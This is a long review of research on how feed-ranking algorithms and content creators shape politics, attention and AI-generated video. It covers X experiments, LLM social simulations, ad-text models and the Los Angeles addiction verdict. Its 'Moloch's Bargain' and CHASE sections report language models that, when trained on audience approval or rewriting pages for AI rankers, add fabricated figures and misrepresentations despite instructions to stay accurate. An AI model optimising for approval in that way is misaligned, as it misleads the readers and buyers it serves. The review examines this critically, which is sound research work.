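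The audit probably understates what the ranking had done by then. Twitter had introduced its feed algorithm in 2016, so people had had seven years to learn what it rewarded, and the tweets they wrote as a result also appeared in the chronological feed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of tweets were angry before the algorithm and 20% are angry now, while 30% of those in the ranked feed are angry. An audit would find a difference of 10 percentage points between the two feeds, although the share of angry tweets that people see has risen by 20. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this problem. For the same reason, a feed experiment on Facebook would have missed the change in their own posts that Polish parties described.

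### Switching X's algorithm on and off

That summer, after Twitter had become X, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Because 24% of them had been using the chronological feed, the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

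| Effect, in percentage points | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. A small sample doesn't explain the lack of significance in the second column, because 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed and only 1,206 on the chronological one. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on a combined index of political attitudes, but it didn't change which party they identified with or how they felt about the other party.

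In the browser data, posts by news outlets made up 26.7% of the chronological feed and 11.3% of the algorithmic one. The algorithm raised the share of posts by political activists from 21.5% to 27.3% and by entertainment accounts from 42.4% to 51.6%. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological feed. Among political posts, the algorithm somewhat favoured conservative ones.

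All of these changes come from the algorithm selecting among creators. News outlets lost more than half of their share of the feed and activists gained share, though neither had to change what they posted. The gains also lasted, because people who were switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Gauthier and colleagues estimate that the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

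During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. The results, published in 2023, showed that these people used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. Gauthier and colleagues point out that switching an algorithm off can't undo its effects if people keep following the accounts it introduced them to. This may explain the lack of change in attitudes that many readers took as good news about algorithms.

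Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen X's chronological feed react differently to an algorithm than people who had never left the default. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The results also depend on what X's algorithm favoured in 2023, so they provide little evidence about other platforms.

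### A ranking system that learned from the test

The researchers in these experiments treated the ranking as something they could switch on or off, but a ranking system also learns from what an experiment leads people to do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on a large short-video platform in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. For a week, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users.

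Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and usage stayed higher for weeks after the reminders stopped. Luo and colleagues think the system had previously shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The reminders supplied the missing data, and the system then recommended more celebrity content.

The platform's plan to reduce late-night viewing backfired without needing any response from creators. An ordinary feed experiment can detect this kind of learning by the system if it runs long enough, because the system adjusts to each user separately. Creators' learning is much harder to detect because they adjust to their whole audience.

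### Assigning people creators

In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), Chmel, Kim and colleagues varied whom people followed and left the ranking alone. Between August and December 2024, they encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The panel had 4,716 members, including control groups.

Some participants got progressive creators who mostly made political videos. Others got progressive creators who mostly covered topics like food or fashion and occasionally discussed a policy issue. A comparison group got creators who almost never mentioned politics. An algorithm matched the five creators to each person's interests.

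A recommendation alone had little effect on what people watched, so the main results come from participants who could earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about their creators' non-political content. They watched 11 to 15 videos per creator on average. Those with either kind of progressive creator moved left on policy by about 0.1 SD compared with those whose creators avoided politics. When they had money to give away, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to favour liberal causes over conservative ones. People who followed the mostly political creators were also several percentage points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris.

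The mostly apolitical creators had about as much effect on policy views with far fewer political videos, and viewers rated them as more informative and trustworthy. A creator who wants to persuade people might therefore do better by rarely posting about politics. This wouldn't show up in engagement figures for individual videos, because the trust that makes one video persuasive comes from the creator's other videos.

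The comparison group, which followed non-political creators, unexpectedly became more conservative than people who followed nobody new. The quizzes had raised participants' time on social media by about 10%, and Chmel and colleagues suggest that this exposed a fairly liberal group to more of the right-leaning content that was doing well at the time. If so, the feed moved these participants to the right while the progressive creators moved others to the left. But the researchers detected no change in the political mix of what participants saw, so this explanation remains a guess.

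The Lawfare podcast *What's Influencing Politics Online?* (DiResta, Lubin and colleagues, 2026) discusses the X experiment and this one as studies of two layers of influence. Both effects are roughly 0.1 SD, but that doesn't mean algorithms and creators matter equally, because one experiment changed a whole feed, while the other added five accounts to a feed and paid people to pay attention. Neither measured how creators respond to an algorithm, since the creators in both were making videos and posts for millions of people outside the experiment.

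### Giving creators more attention

To see how creators respond, an experimenter has to change what happens to them. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026) did this in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* with 4.9 million Twitter users who posted at least once during about two weeks in September 2021. For a random third of them, Twitter multiplied the ranking score of every tweet by 16. Users couldn't see this change, only the likes, retweets and replies that came in.

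Boosted users received 724 of these responses on average, compared with 269 for the others. But the median was eight in both groups, so the typical boosted user would hardly have noticed a difference, and a small number of accounts must have received most of the extra responses.

In the two weeks after the boost, boosted users spent about 1% more time on Twitter and posted about 1.7% more tweets. Dividing the extra time by the extra responses gives 0.8 seconds per response. The researchers prefer a method that accounts for differences in how much extra attention people received and how they reacted to it, which gives an average of about 8 seconds. The large gap between the two estimates is a concern, but it may arise because the simple calculation is dominated by accounts that received thousands of extra responses, each of which had little effect on them.

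Under the second method, most people barely reacted, but the most responsive 1% spent an extra 2.4 minutes on Twitter for each additional response. They tended to have older accounts and more followers but to use Twitter less regularly. The study doesn't show that the people who make most of a platform's popular content resemble this group, but if they do, an average over all users could badly understate how much creators respond.

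Earlier experiments on feedback had mixed results. As Mummalaneni and colleagues recount, Toubia and Stephen (2013) added fake followers to some Twitter accounts and concluded that people post partly because they enjoy it but more for their image. Two smaller experiments that manipulated peer recognition found no significant effect on how active contributors were afterwards.

These experiments measured how active people were, not what kinds of posts they made. The Twitter boost wasn't suited to measuring the latter because it applied to everything a user posted, so it gave nobody a reason to favor one kind of post over another. Creators adapt to a ranking system because it treats some posts differently from others. A better test would boost only some kinds of posts for a random group of creators, then check whether those creators made more of them.

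Most of the evidence on what people make is observational. Mukerjee, Yang and Peng (2023), in *Metrics in action*, studied more than 2.2 million Facebook posts by 29 American news outlets between 2015 and 2019. Topics that got more engagement received more coverage later, but outlets differed widely in how strongly they responded. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Gurjar and colleagues, who found that users who suddenly became popular then posted more often and made their posts more like the one that had succeeded. Both results are consistent with creators adapting, but nobody assigned the popularity at random. A news outlet, for example, might return to a popular topic because the story was still developing.

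### Simulated platforms

A simulation can change everyone's ranking at once and let the effects build up. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model. They based the users on respondents to an American election survey and gave each one a political identity, an occupation and hobbies. At each of 10,000 steps, a random user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone.

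The simulated platform soon developed familiar problems. About 92% of follows linked users on the same political side, and 10% of the posts got 90% of the reposts. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, with a correlation of 0.11, although the correlation was close to zero in one of the five runs.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms", and so may come from the way people repost and follow. But their basic platform had a simple ranking algorithm. Each user saw five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from strangers.

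When the researchers replaced the five popular posts with the most recent ones, the Gini coefficient for followers dropped from 0.83 to 0.51, and the most followed user had 56 followers instead of 203. The partisan clustering didn't shrink. So in this model, much of the concentration of attention depends on ranking by popularity, but the clustering doesn't.

The chronological feed also strengthened the link between being extreme and being influential. Larooij and Törnberg suggest that extreme posts may stand out more when the posts around them are unremarkable. Promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning weakened the link and slightly reduced the clustering, but it concentrated attention on the few posts with high scores.

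It's unclear how far any of this applies to people. Larooij and Törnberg found the same main patterns with two other language models, but they warn that such models carry biases and are hard to check against real behaviour. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) cites their later review, whose title calls validation "the central challenge" for the method.

A simulation's results can depend heavily on its set-up. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes rebuilding another team's simulation of echo chambers. The main result appeared again, but it was weaker when the simulated users formed opinions in a simpler way. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) tests such simulations by varying things like how much users remember and how many posts they see.

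Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026), in *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, used simpler simulated users, which follow fixed rules. They crossed four platform designs with two ranking rules. On the version of Reddit, posts stay within groups. On the version of Twitter they pass between followers, and the version of Facebook has friends, groups and pages. On the version of TikTok, every post can reach everyone. One ranking rule puts the newest post first and the other puts the most reshared post first. The table gives the average quality of what users saw, on a scale from −1 to 1:

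| Simulated platform | Newest first | Most reshared first |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.364 | 0.364 |
| Facebook | 0.409 | 0.481 |
| Twitter | 0.423 | 0.482 |
| TikTok | 0.382 | 0.032 |

Ranking by popularity slightly improved quality on the simulated Facebook and Twitter. Users there reshared only posts that were good enough for them, so a post could become popular only if it was good enough for several users. On the simulated TikTok, a few of the earliest posts filled everyone's feed, and later posts could not displace them. The quality of those early posts depended on chance, and average quality ranged from −0.24 to 0.44 in ten runs that differed only in their random numbers.

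The effect of a ranking rule can therefore depend heavily on the platform, which is a good reason not to apply a result from X to TikTok. But the two most striking results probably owe a lot to how the simulations were set up. The real TikTok, unlike the simulated one, personalizes its feed and doesn't show everyone the same old posts indefinitely. The simulated Reddit had 10,000 users but only 2,000 links between users and groups, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no group and had no posts to rank. Under either rule, more than 99% of the posts went unseen.

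Both simulations model selection but not adaptation by creators. Saeed and colleagues deliberately kept the quality of new posts the same in every condition. Larooij and Törnberg let users gain and lose followers but measured only who became influential, not whether they changed what they wrote to get more reposts, as language models trained on audience feedback do.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that picks creators at random, changes the ranking for their whole audience, and waits for them to respond. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that small tests miss this response because creators take time to change their style, format and posting times, and their pay may still depend on the old ranking during the test.

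Running a small test for longer wouldn't help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new ranking favours calm videos. A calm video gets 120,000 views if the whole audience has the new ranking and 80,000 if it has the old one. A sensational video gets 100,000 either way. If 1% of users have the new ranking, the calm video gets 80,400 views, so creators would lose views by switching from sensational videos to calm ones, however long the test lasts. They gain by switching only when more than half of their audience has the new ranking.

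Engineers could instead choose creators at random and apply the new ranking to their posts for all viewers. But creators compete for the same places in the feed, so whatever helps one group hurts the other. This is called interference, where the treatment of one group affects the results of another. Suppose 100 creators each get 10 hours of viewing a day, and a boost raises ten of them to 19 hours. If the total stays the same, the other ninety fall to 9 hours. The boosted creators now get 10 hours more than the rest, so the boost seems to add 10 hours, but boosting all 100 would add nothing.

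Mummalaneni and colleagues make the same point about their own experiment. If Twitter had multiplied everyone's scores by 16, every feed would have kept its old order. They could largely ignore the harm to other users because the boosted users were only about 0.8% of Twitter's active users. An experiment meant to change what creators make across a whole platform has to boost a larger share.

Imitation causes interference too. If creators under the new ranking discover that calm videos do well, creators under the old one may copy them, and the difference between the groups shrinks as the effect spreads. Ranking systems can also carry information between groups. *Measuring service level learning effects in search via query randomized experiments* explains that search engines usually share data such as click rates across all the versions they are testing. What people do in one group then changes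 the results the other group sees, and if both groups benefit equally from a change, the test can't detect it. To address this, the paper proposes randomizing search queries instead of users.

For creators, the nearest equivalent would be to randomize whole markets. A platform could take 40 countries whose creators mostly have local audiences, introduce the new ranking in a random 20 of them, and keep it there for a year or more. It would also need to train the ranking model separately for each country. Once creators had adapted, it could show the other ranking to a random 1% of users in every country. That would fill in all four cells of the earlier two-by-two calculation.

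The platform would have hundreds of millions of users in such an experiment but only 40 independent results, because creators in one country all respond to the same conditions. If k is the number of countries in each group and s is the standard deviation of the change from country to country, the smallest effect that the experiment could reliably detect is roughly

2.8 × s × √(2/k)

The 2.8 is the sum of the 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for headline tests. Suppose regretted viewing would change by different amounts in different countries even without the experiment, with an s of 10%. With 20 countries in each group, the experiment could detect an effect of about 9%. Detecting an effect of 2% would take 392 countries in each group, or 784 in total, which is about four times as many as exist. Using smaller units, such as cities or language communities, would provide more units to compare, but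 more creators would then have audiences in both groups.

English-language creators are the hardest case, since many of them have viewers around the world and will make whatever suits most of their audience. Over a year, an election or a rival app could also disturb the comparison. And a company might reasonably hesitate to impose a ranking on 20 countries if it expected the ranking to make people miserable or lose money.

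Platforms have begun to study a related problem. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when a recommender tries out items it knows little about. Ordinary A/B tests often made this look useless or harmful. The researchers argue that such tests miss its effect on the whole collection of content, so they designed experiments to measure how that collection grows and how its growth affects users later.

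## Language models as content creators

Human creators are hard to experiment on because they compete for the same viewers and copy one another. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to generate writing, is much easier to experiment on. Researchers can train one copy on an audience's reactions, leave another copy unchanged, and count how often each produces fabricated claims.

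### Training on what an audience picks

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions for all three tasks told them to stay true to the source. Training worked like this:

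1. The model writes two versions of a message about the same product, candidate or article.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, write down their thoughts and pick the version they prefer.
3. The researchers discard the less popular version and train the model to write more like the other.
4. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions.

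For each task, the models trained on 1,024 items and then competed against their untrained versions on 1,024 new ones. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of these contests and Llama's sales pitches won 55.9%. Qwen's sales pitches won 50.5%, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for several kinds of harm. These are the shares it flagged before and after text feedback:

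| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populism in campaigns | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation in social posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

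Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou mostly emphasize relative increases, which can make rare events sound dramatic. Llama's 39.8% rise in unsafe encouragement was an increase from 10 to 14 posts out of 1,024. Qwen's 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, from 17 posts to 49, is more serious. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

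Here, "disinformation" means only that a checker found a number that wasn't in the source, as when an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and a trained model wrote 80. This test misses invented quotations, and it flags correct figures that the source doesn't contain. The test for populism looked for phrases such as "take back", which a candidate can use without lying.

Still, made-up numbers might spread because a precise figure makes a post more vivid, and the simulated audience had no instructions to compare the post with the article. If real readers respond the same way, a model could exploit this weakness even if no one asked it to mislead people.

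### How far to trust the simulated audience

The simulated people had short biographies based on fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. One could reasonably doubt that a model trained to please them would please anyone else.

El and Zou therefore showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the simulated result. But the 925 choices came from 38 people judging 49 pairs, so they aren't independent. If everyone had agreed about each pair, the result would amount to about 28 wins out of 49, which could easily happen by chance. The evidence is probably stronger than that, but weaker than the reported significance test suggests.

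The human check also covered only one model and one task. It tested whether the new descriptions were more persuasive, not whether buyers would have spotted a false claim. El and Zou point out that real users can use outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which might reduce the harms.

They also repeated the experiments with a second simulated audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3% in relative terms, averaged over both models and both training methods. But disinformation in campaigns didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

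The second experiment also shows roughly how noisy these rates are. The untrained Llama added numbers to 7.78% of its social posts in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second. It hadn't yet learned from either audience, so the gap must come from chance or some other difference between the runs. The gap is nearly as large as Llama's fall from 7.78% to 5.53% after training. Qwen's increase looks more reliable, since text feedback raised its rate to 4.79% with both audiences. But with the simpler training method, Qwen's rate rose with the first audience and fell slightly with the second.

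El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, but not with models trained on randomly chosen versions. Training a model on its own writing might make it less accurate whichever versions it learns from. Qwen's sales pitches may be an example of this, because a larger share contained misrepresentations after training, even though the audience barely preferred them to the original model's pitches.

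### Rewriting documents for a ranking model

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, did include a random comparison. They simulated websites that keep rewriting their pages so that AI search tools will recommend them. Three of their six collections contain product descriptions, and the other three contain documents for answering questions. Each has 20 queries, with five to ten documents competing for each one. The simulation runs for 20 rounds:

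1. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the documents for each query. It does this five times with the documents in different orders, and the simulation averages the results.
2. Software measures 25 features of every document, such as its length, headings and citations. It finds the five that best distinguish the top tenth from the rest.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini rewrites about 29% of the other documents, moving those five features towards the winners' averages. Its instructions forbid inventing facts.
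4. Every five rounds, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

Documents become more like the winners because the third step makes them. The interesting question is whether resembling the winners remains a sign of quality. Gao and colleagues measure this with a rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Collection | Correlation at start | Correlation at end | Quality at start | Quality at end |
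|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation was weak to begin with, and it fell in all six collections, by 0.068 on average. It didn't fall steadily. In the news collection it was 0.191 in round 15, higher than at the start, so if the simulation had stopped five rounds earlier, the correlation would not have fallen in all six.

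Quality changed little in most collections. It fell by 0.18 points for books and rose by 0.11 for retail. So the features associated with success became a poorer guide to quality, but the documents generally didn't get much worse. They also didn't become noticeably more alike, although the simulation's full name includes the word "homogenization".

Rewriting alone might have weakened the correlation. If a language model gives every document the same polish, it could remove differences that used to identify the good ones, whatever target it is aiming for. Gao and colleagues therefore reran three of the collections with randomly chosen targets. This kept the rewriting but removed the incentive that came from the ranking:

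| Change in correlation | Targets from the ranking | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

Adapting to the ranking therefore seems to cause most of the decline, though rewriting alone might account for about a third of it in the news collection. The debate result is less convincing than it looks, because the random-target runs there started with a correlation of only 0.009, compared with 0.104 in the main runs, so there was almost no correlation to lose.

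The rewrites were mostly faithful. Another AI model audited 3,472 of them and found made-up content in 3.4%. But errors can build up, because a document that never reached the top tenth would be rewritten about 5.7 times on average in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carried an independent 3.4% risk, about 18% of such documents would acquire at least one fabrication (1 − 0.966^5.7). Some of the instructions may have encouraged fabrication, because they asked for more expert quotations while forbidding the model to invent any.

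The simulation's biggest simplification is that the ranking model never changes. Real ranking systems retrain on people's behaviour, and engineers step in when a trick spreads, as Facebook's did with clickbait. Retraining could make a trick less effective once everyone uses it, or reinforce it if people keep clicking. The simulation can't show which, because it has no clicks and no readers apart from the AI judge. It isolates how creators adapt, whereas the simulated social networks mostly isolated selection among creators.

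### Advertising text trained on clicks

Meta has let advertisers use a language model trained on real people's clicks. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, AdLlama, which suggests new versions of text that an advertiser has written.

Advertisers on Facebook already tested several texts with the same image, title and target audience. Meta's researchers turned these old tests into pairs, marked the text with the higher click-through rate as the better one, and trained a second model to score any piece of ad text. The usual formula for this is

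chance that text A beats text B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An ad that scores 0.3 higher than another, for example, has a 57% chance of winning. The researchers then trained AdLlama to write ads that would get high scores. They subtracted points when its writing drifted too far from the earlier model's. They also subtracted points for length, because otherwise its ads tended to be too long.

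In early 2024, Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks on 34,849 American advertisers. The comparison group also had an AI tool, trained to imitate good examples without using click data. AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The standard error is large, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, averaging 19.9 compared with 16.8 in the other group.

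The effect on each ad is small, but it changes how the search works. Upworthy learned a little about one story from each test, and other publishers could only guess why the winner had won. AdLlama pools the results of many advertisers' tests, so a new bakery can benefit without seeing any of them. A model can also learn from many differences in clicks that are each too slight to be much use to the advertiser who ran the test.

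The advertiser then approves up to five of the versions AdLlama suggests, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best. The tested version of AdLlama learned only from past ads, not from the results of its own. Jiang and colleagues suggest feeding those results back to the model so that it can try new kinds of text and discover trends.

The test measured only clicks, views and the number of ads, so it can't show whether the new text was less accurate or whether buyers were happy. The researchers would have preferred to train on purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. *Moloch's Bargain* gives a reason to check the ads for invented details, though the comparison is imperfect because an advertiser has to approve each text and can be held responsible for its claims.

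### How much AI video there is

Unlike advertisers, some operators have no product to sell and post AI videos in bulk just for the views. Several 2026 studies have tried to measure how many of these videos there are.

Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026), in *Measured from the feed*, estimated how many videos people generate with AI services. They found 3.3 million public videos on the feed of Sora, OpenAI's video app, over 54 days between February and April, or about 61,000 a day. They added data from a public counter on another service, HeyGen, and figures published by six more providers, and estimated a total of 6.2 to 9.5 billion videos for 2026. Grok Imagine accounts for more than half of the lower estimate.

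Even 6.2 billion generated clips a year is 17 million a day, close to the 20 million videos people upload to YouTube daily. But someone who generates ten clips may post one or none, so these totals don't show how many reach an audience.

Kapwing, a company that makes video-editing software, opened new accounts and counted how much of their feeds was "AI slop", the popular name for low-quality content mass-produced with AI. It found that slop made up 59% of the videos on TikTok's For You feed (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*) and about a fifth of the first 500 Shorts on YouTube (Monitor, *TikTok kaže trikrat več UI-brozge kot YouTube*).

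*Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing also examined 10,742 TikTok videos. According to Monitor, these came from 20 categories, and children's content had the most slop, followed by science and education, health, and history. Categories where a video has to show a person had much less. Children's videos were also easy to make cheaply before AI. The Elsagate producers, for example, used a few costumes.

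A new account shows only what a platform recommends before it knows anything about the viewer. YouTube raised this objection to an earlier Kapwing report, which it called isolated and unverified. Forbes' *YouTube的AI生死局* (2026) then tested an account with a long history and found that 35 of 200 Shorts, or 17.5%, were AI-generated. That is only slightly lower than Kapwing's figure for new accounts. However, the Forbes figure comes from one account and includes all AI videos, even any good ones.

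*AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) describes channels that draw huge audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-voting American states.

### What YouTube has done about it

YouTube has removed 16 of the largest AI slop channels, which had a combined 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). YouTube is also testing surveys that ask viewers to identify slop. But human creators who never show their faces say the crackdown penalizes them too. A person who narrates over stock footage can look much like an automated channel.

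AI videos are still allowed, and McClure (2026), in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*, describes rules about which of them can earn money. YouTube tightened these rules in July. According to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), a channel can't earn advertising revenue if it uploads large numbers of videos that are

- low-quality and repetitive,
- emotionally manipulative, or
- presented by AI-generated people discussing sensitive issues.

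The second category comes close to banning payment for exploiting an audience weakness. It is also the hardest to apply, since plenty of respected films manipulate their viewers' emotions. The rules affect pay, so they do little to stop an operator who wants to spread a political story or makes money from a scam. YouTube also demotes re-uploaded Shorts, but that may not help either, because a newly generated video isn't a copy.

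Creators fear that another YouTube decision, a new way of counting views, will encourage slop (Mendez, 2026, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*). A channel could now build up an impressive public total from videos that people immediately swipe past, and a careless sponsor might pay for those views.

A former YouTube executive told Forbes that the ranking will eventually solve the problem, because viewers will spend less time on poor videos, which will then rank lower. But watch time also rewards videos that keep people waiting for something that never happens.

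### When making another version costs almost nothing

Upworthy told its writers to draft 25 headlines per story. A language model can write 1,000 in minutes, and the best of 1,000 should do much better than the best of 25. As an invented example, suppose that one video in six gets at least 4.5 times the median number of views, and that views follow a lognormal curve, which is often used for such lopsided data. The best of ten videos would typically get about nine times the median, and the best of 1,000 about 120 times.

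Low costs also let videos with few views make money. If advertising pays $2 per thousand views, a video that costs $500 to make needs 250,000 views to break even, while one that costs $1 needs only 500. An operator with $1 videos can afford to post hundreds that almost nobody likes and continue with whichever format happens to attract viewers. No one making the videos has to understand the format or even watch them, so Bridle's comparison with T-shirt slogans that no one had read fits these operators well.

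It has become easy to make many versions of a piece of content, but testing them still takes many viewers. Suppose an operator makes 1,000 equally good thumbnails, each with a true click-through rate of 4%, and shows each one to 1,000 people. The best performer will have a measured rate of about 6% by luck alone. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 5% from one of 4% takes about 6,700 viewers per version, or 6.7 million for the whole set. A small operator can't get that many, and all operators are competing for a limited supply of attention.

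This makes artificial audiences attractive. El and Zou's simulated shoppers and Meta's scoring model can both rate a million versions without showing any to a person. But searching for the versions that such a model rates highest also turns up versions that it overrates. If the scoring model slightly overrates exclamation marks, a language model trained on its scores will use too many, so people would need to check the results occasionally.

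Coignion and colleagues estimate that each AI video uses about 100 watt-hours of electricity, including training and idle machines, so 1,000 videos use as much as a typical American home does in three or four days. They suggest that the expense of making video may restrain providers, as the expense of making text and images has not. OpenAI closed the Sora app in 2026, shortly after the researchers' count ended.

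### When one company is both creator and ranking system

A company that owns both a ranking system and a video model can make videos and also record how each viewer responds to them.

Meta (2026) told investors on its July earnings call that its Muse image and video models would add a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" to posts from friends and creators. YouTube, whose parent company Google makes video models, launched a tool in April for creating digital avatars in Shorts. YouTube now provides some of the tools for making videos, ranks the videos, pays for some of them and decides which count as slop.

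Meta already has a feed of AI videos called Vibes. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* explains that people can make a clip from scratch or remix one they find, then share it. It isn't clear how popular Vibes is. Meta reported that content made in its AI app had tripled in a year, but Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed of soulless, AI-generated* notes that Vibes had launched only that September, and that people previously had no simple way to make such videos there.

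Vibes still has creators, since someone has to request each video, although they contribute less than a person with a camera does. If Meta made videos for each viewer without any requests, there would be no independent creators to gain reach or change their style. One program would propose videos, another would choose among them, and Meta could alter both.

Distinguishing creation from ranking would still help engineers find the cause of a problem. They could keep the video model fixed and change the ranking, or do the reverse, and so fill in all four cells of the two-by-two table. They could even let the video model adapt separately for a random group of users, which is nearly impossible with human creators.

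Outsiders would probably learn less about videos that a platform makes for one child, because other people might never see them and researchers can't find them by searching. Parents and journalists noticed Elsagate because many children came across the same videos.

Human creators also sometimes hold back. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid the attacks that worked best, and Moonbug changed a line about pacifiers because babies were watching. Software trained on engagement will hold back only if someone builds in that restraint, and *Moloch's Bargain* suggests that an instruction to stick to the facts may not be enough. Meta's researchers could penalize long advertisements because length is easy for software to measure. To penalize videos that people later regret watching, a company would need to keep surveying viewers and accept some loss of engagement from acting on their answers.

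## The Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided whether Meta and YouTube were responsible for harm to a young woman who had used their apps compulsively since childhood. The jurors were instructed to disregard the posts and videos she had seen, which excluded nearly everything creators had contributed.

### Why the case was about design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, shields online platforms from legal responsibility for what their users post. If someone posts lies about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote the post but generally not Facebook. Mike Masnick, who defends the law in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), says its purpose is to put liability on whoever did the wrong.

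That works well when a single post does the damage, but not when a child can't stop watching. The harm may then come from thousands of videos that each add a few minutes. Hardly any of their creators did anything a court could punish, so nobody is responsible unless the platform is.

The plaintiff's lawyers sued over how the companies had built their apps. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), they argued that endless feeds, constant notifications, autoplaying videos and beauty filters had created a "digital casino" that young people couldn't stop using.

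### The trial

The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, was 20. She started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, though Michigan Public says she joined Instagram at 11. She testified that she had withdrawn from friends and family and developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance.

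Kaley was a creator as well as a viewer. Her lawyers held up a 35-foot collage of selfies she had posted to Instagram, many of them altered with beauty filters. At school she used to run to the bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She learned from those likes what to post next, much as a professional creator does from an analytics dashboard.

The jury saw an internal document in which Meta staff wrote that to win big with teenagers, the company had to "bring them in as tweens", although Instagram's minimum age is 13.

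Meta argued that Kaley's problems had other causes. It pointed to medical records of emotional and physical abuse at home, and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media and that Kaley had used it less as she grew older. By its figures, she had averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, the part of YouTube with an endless feed, since Shorts launched in 2020.

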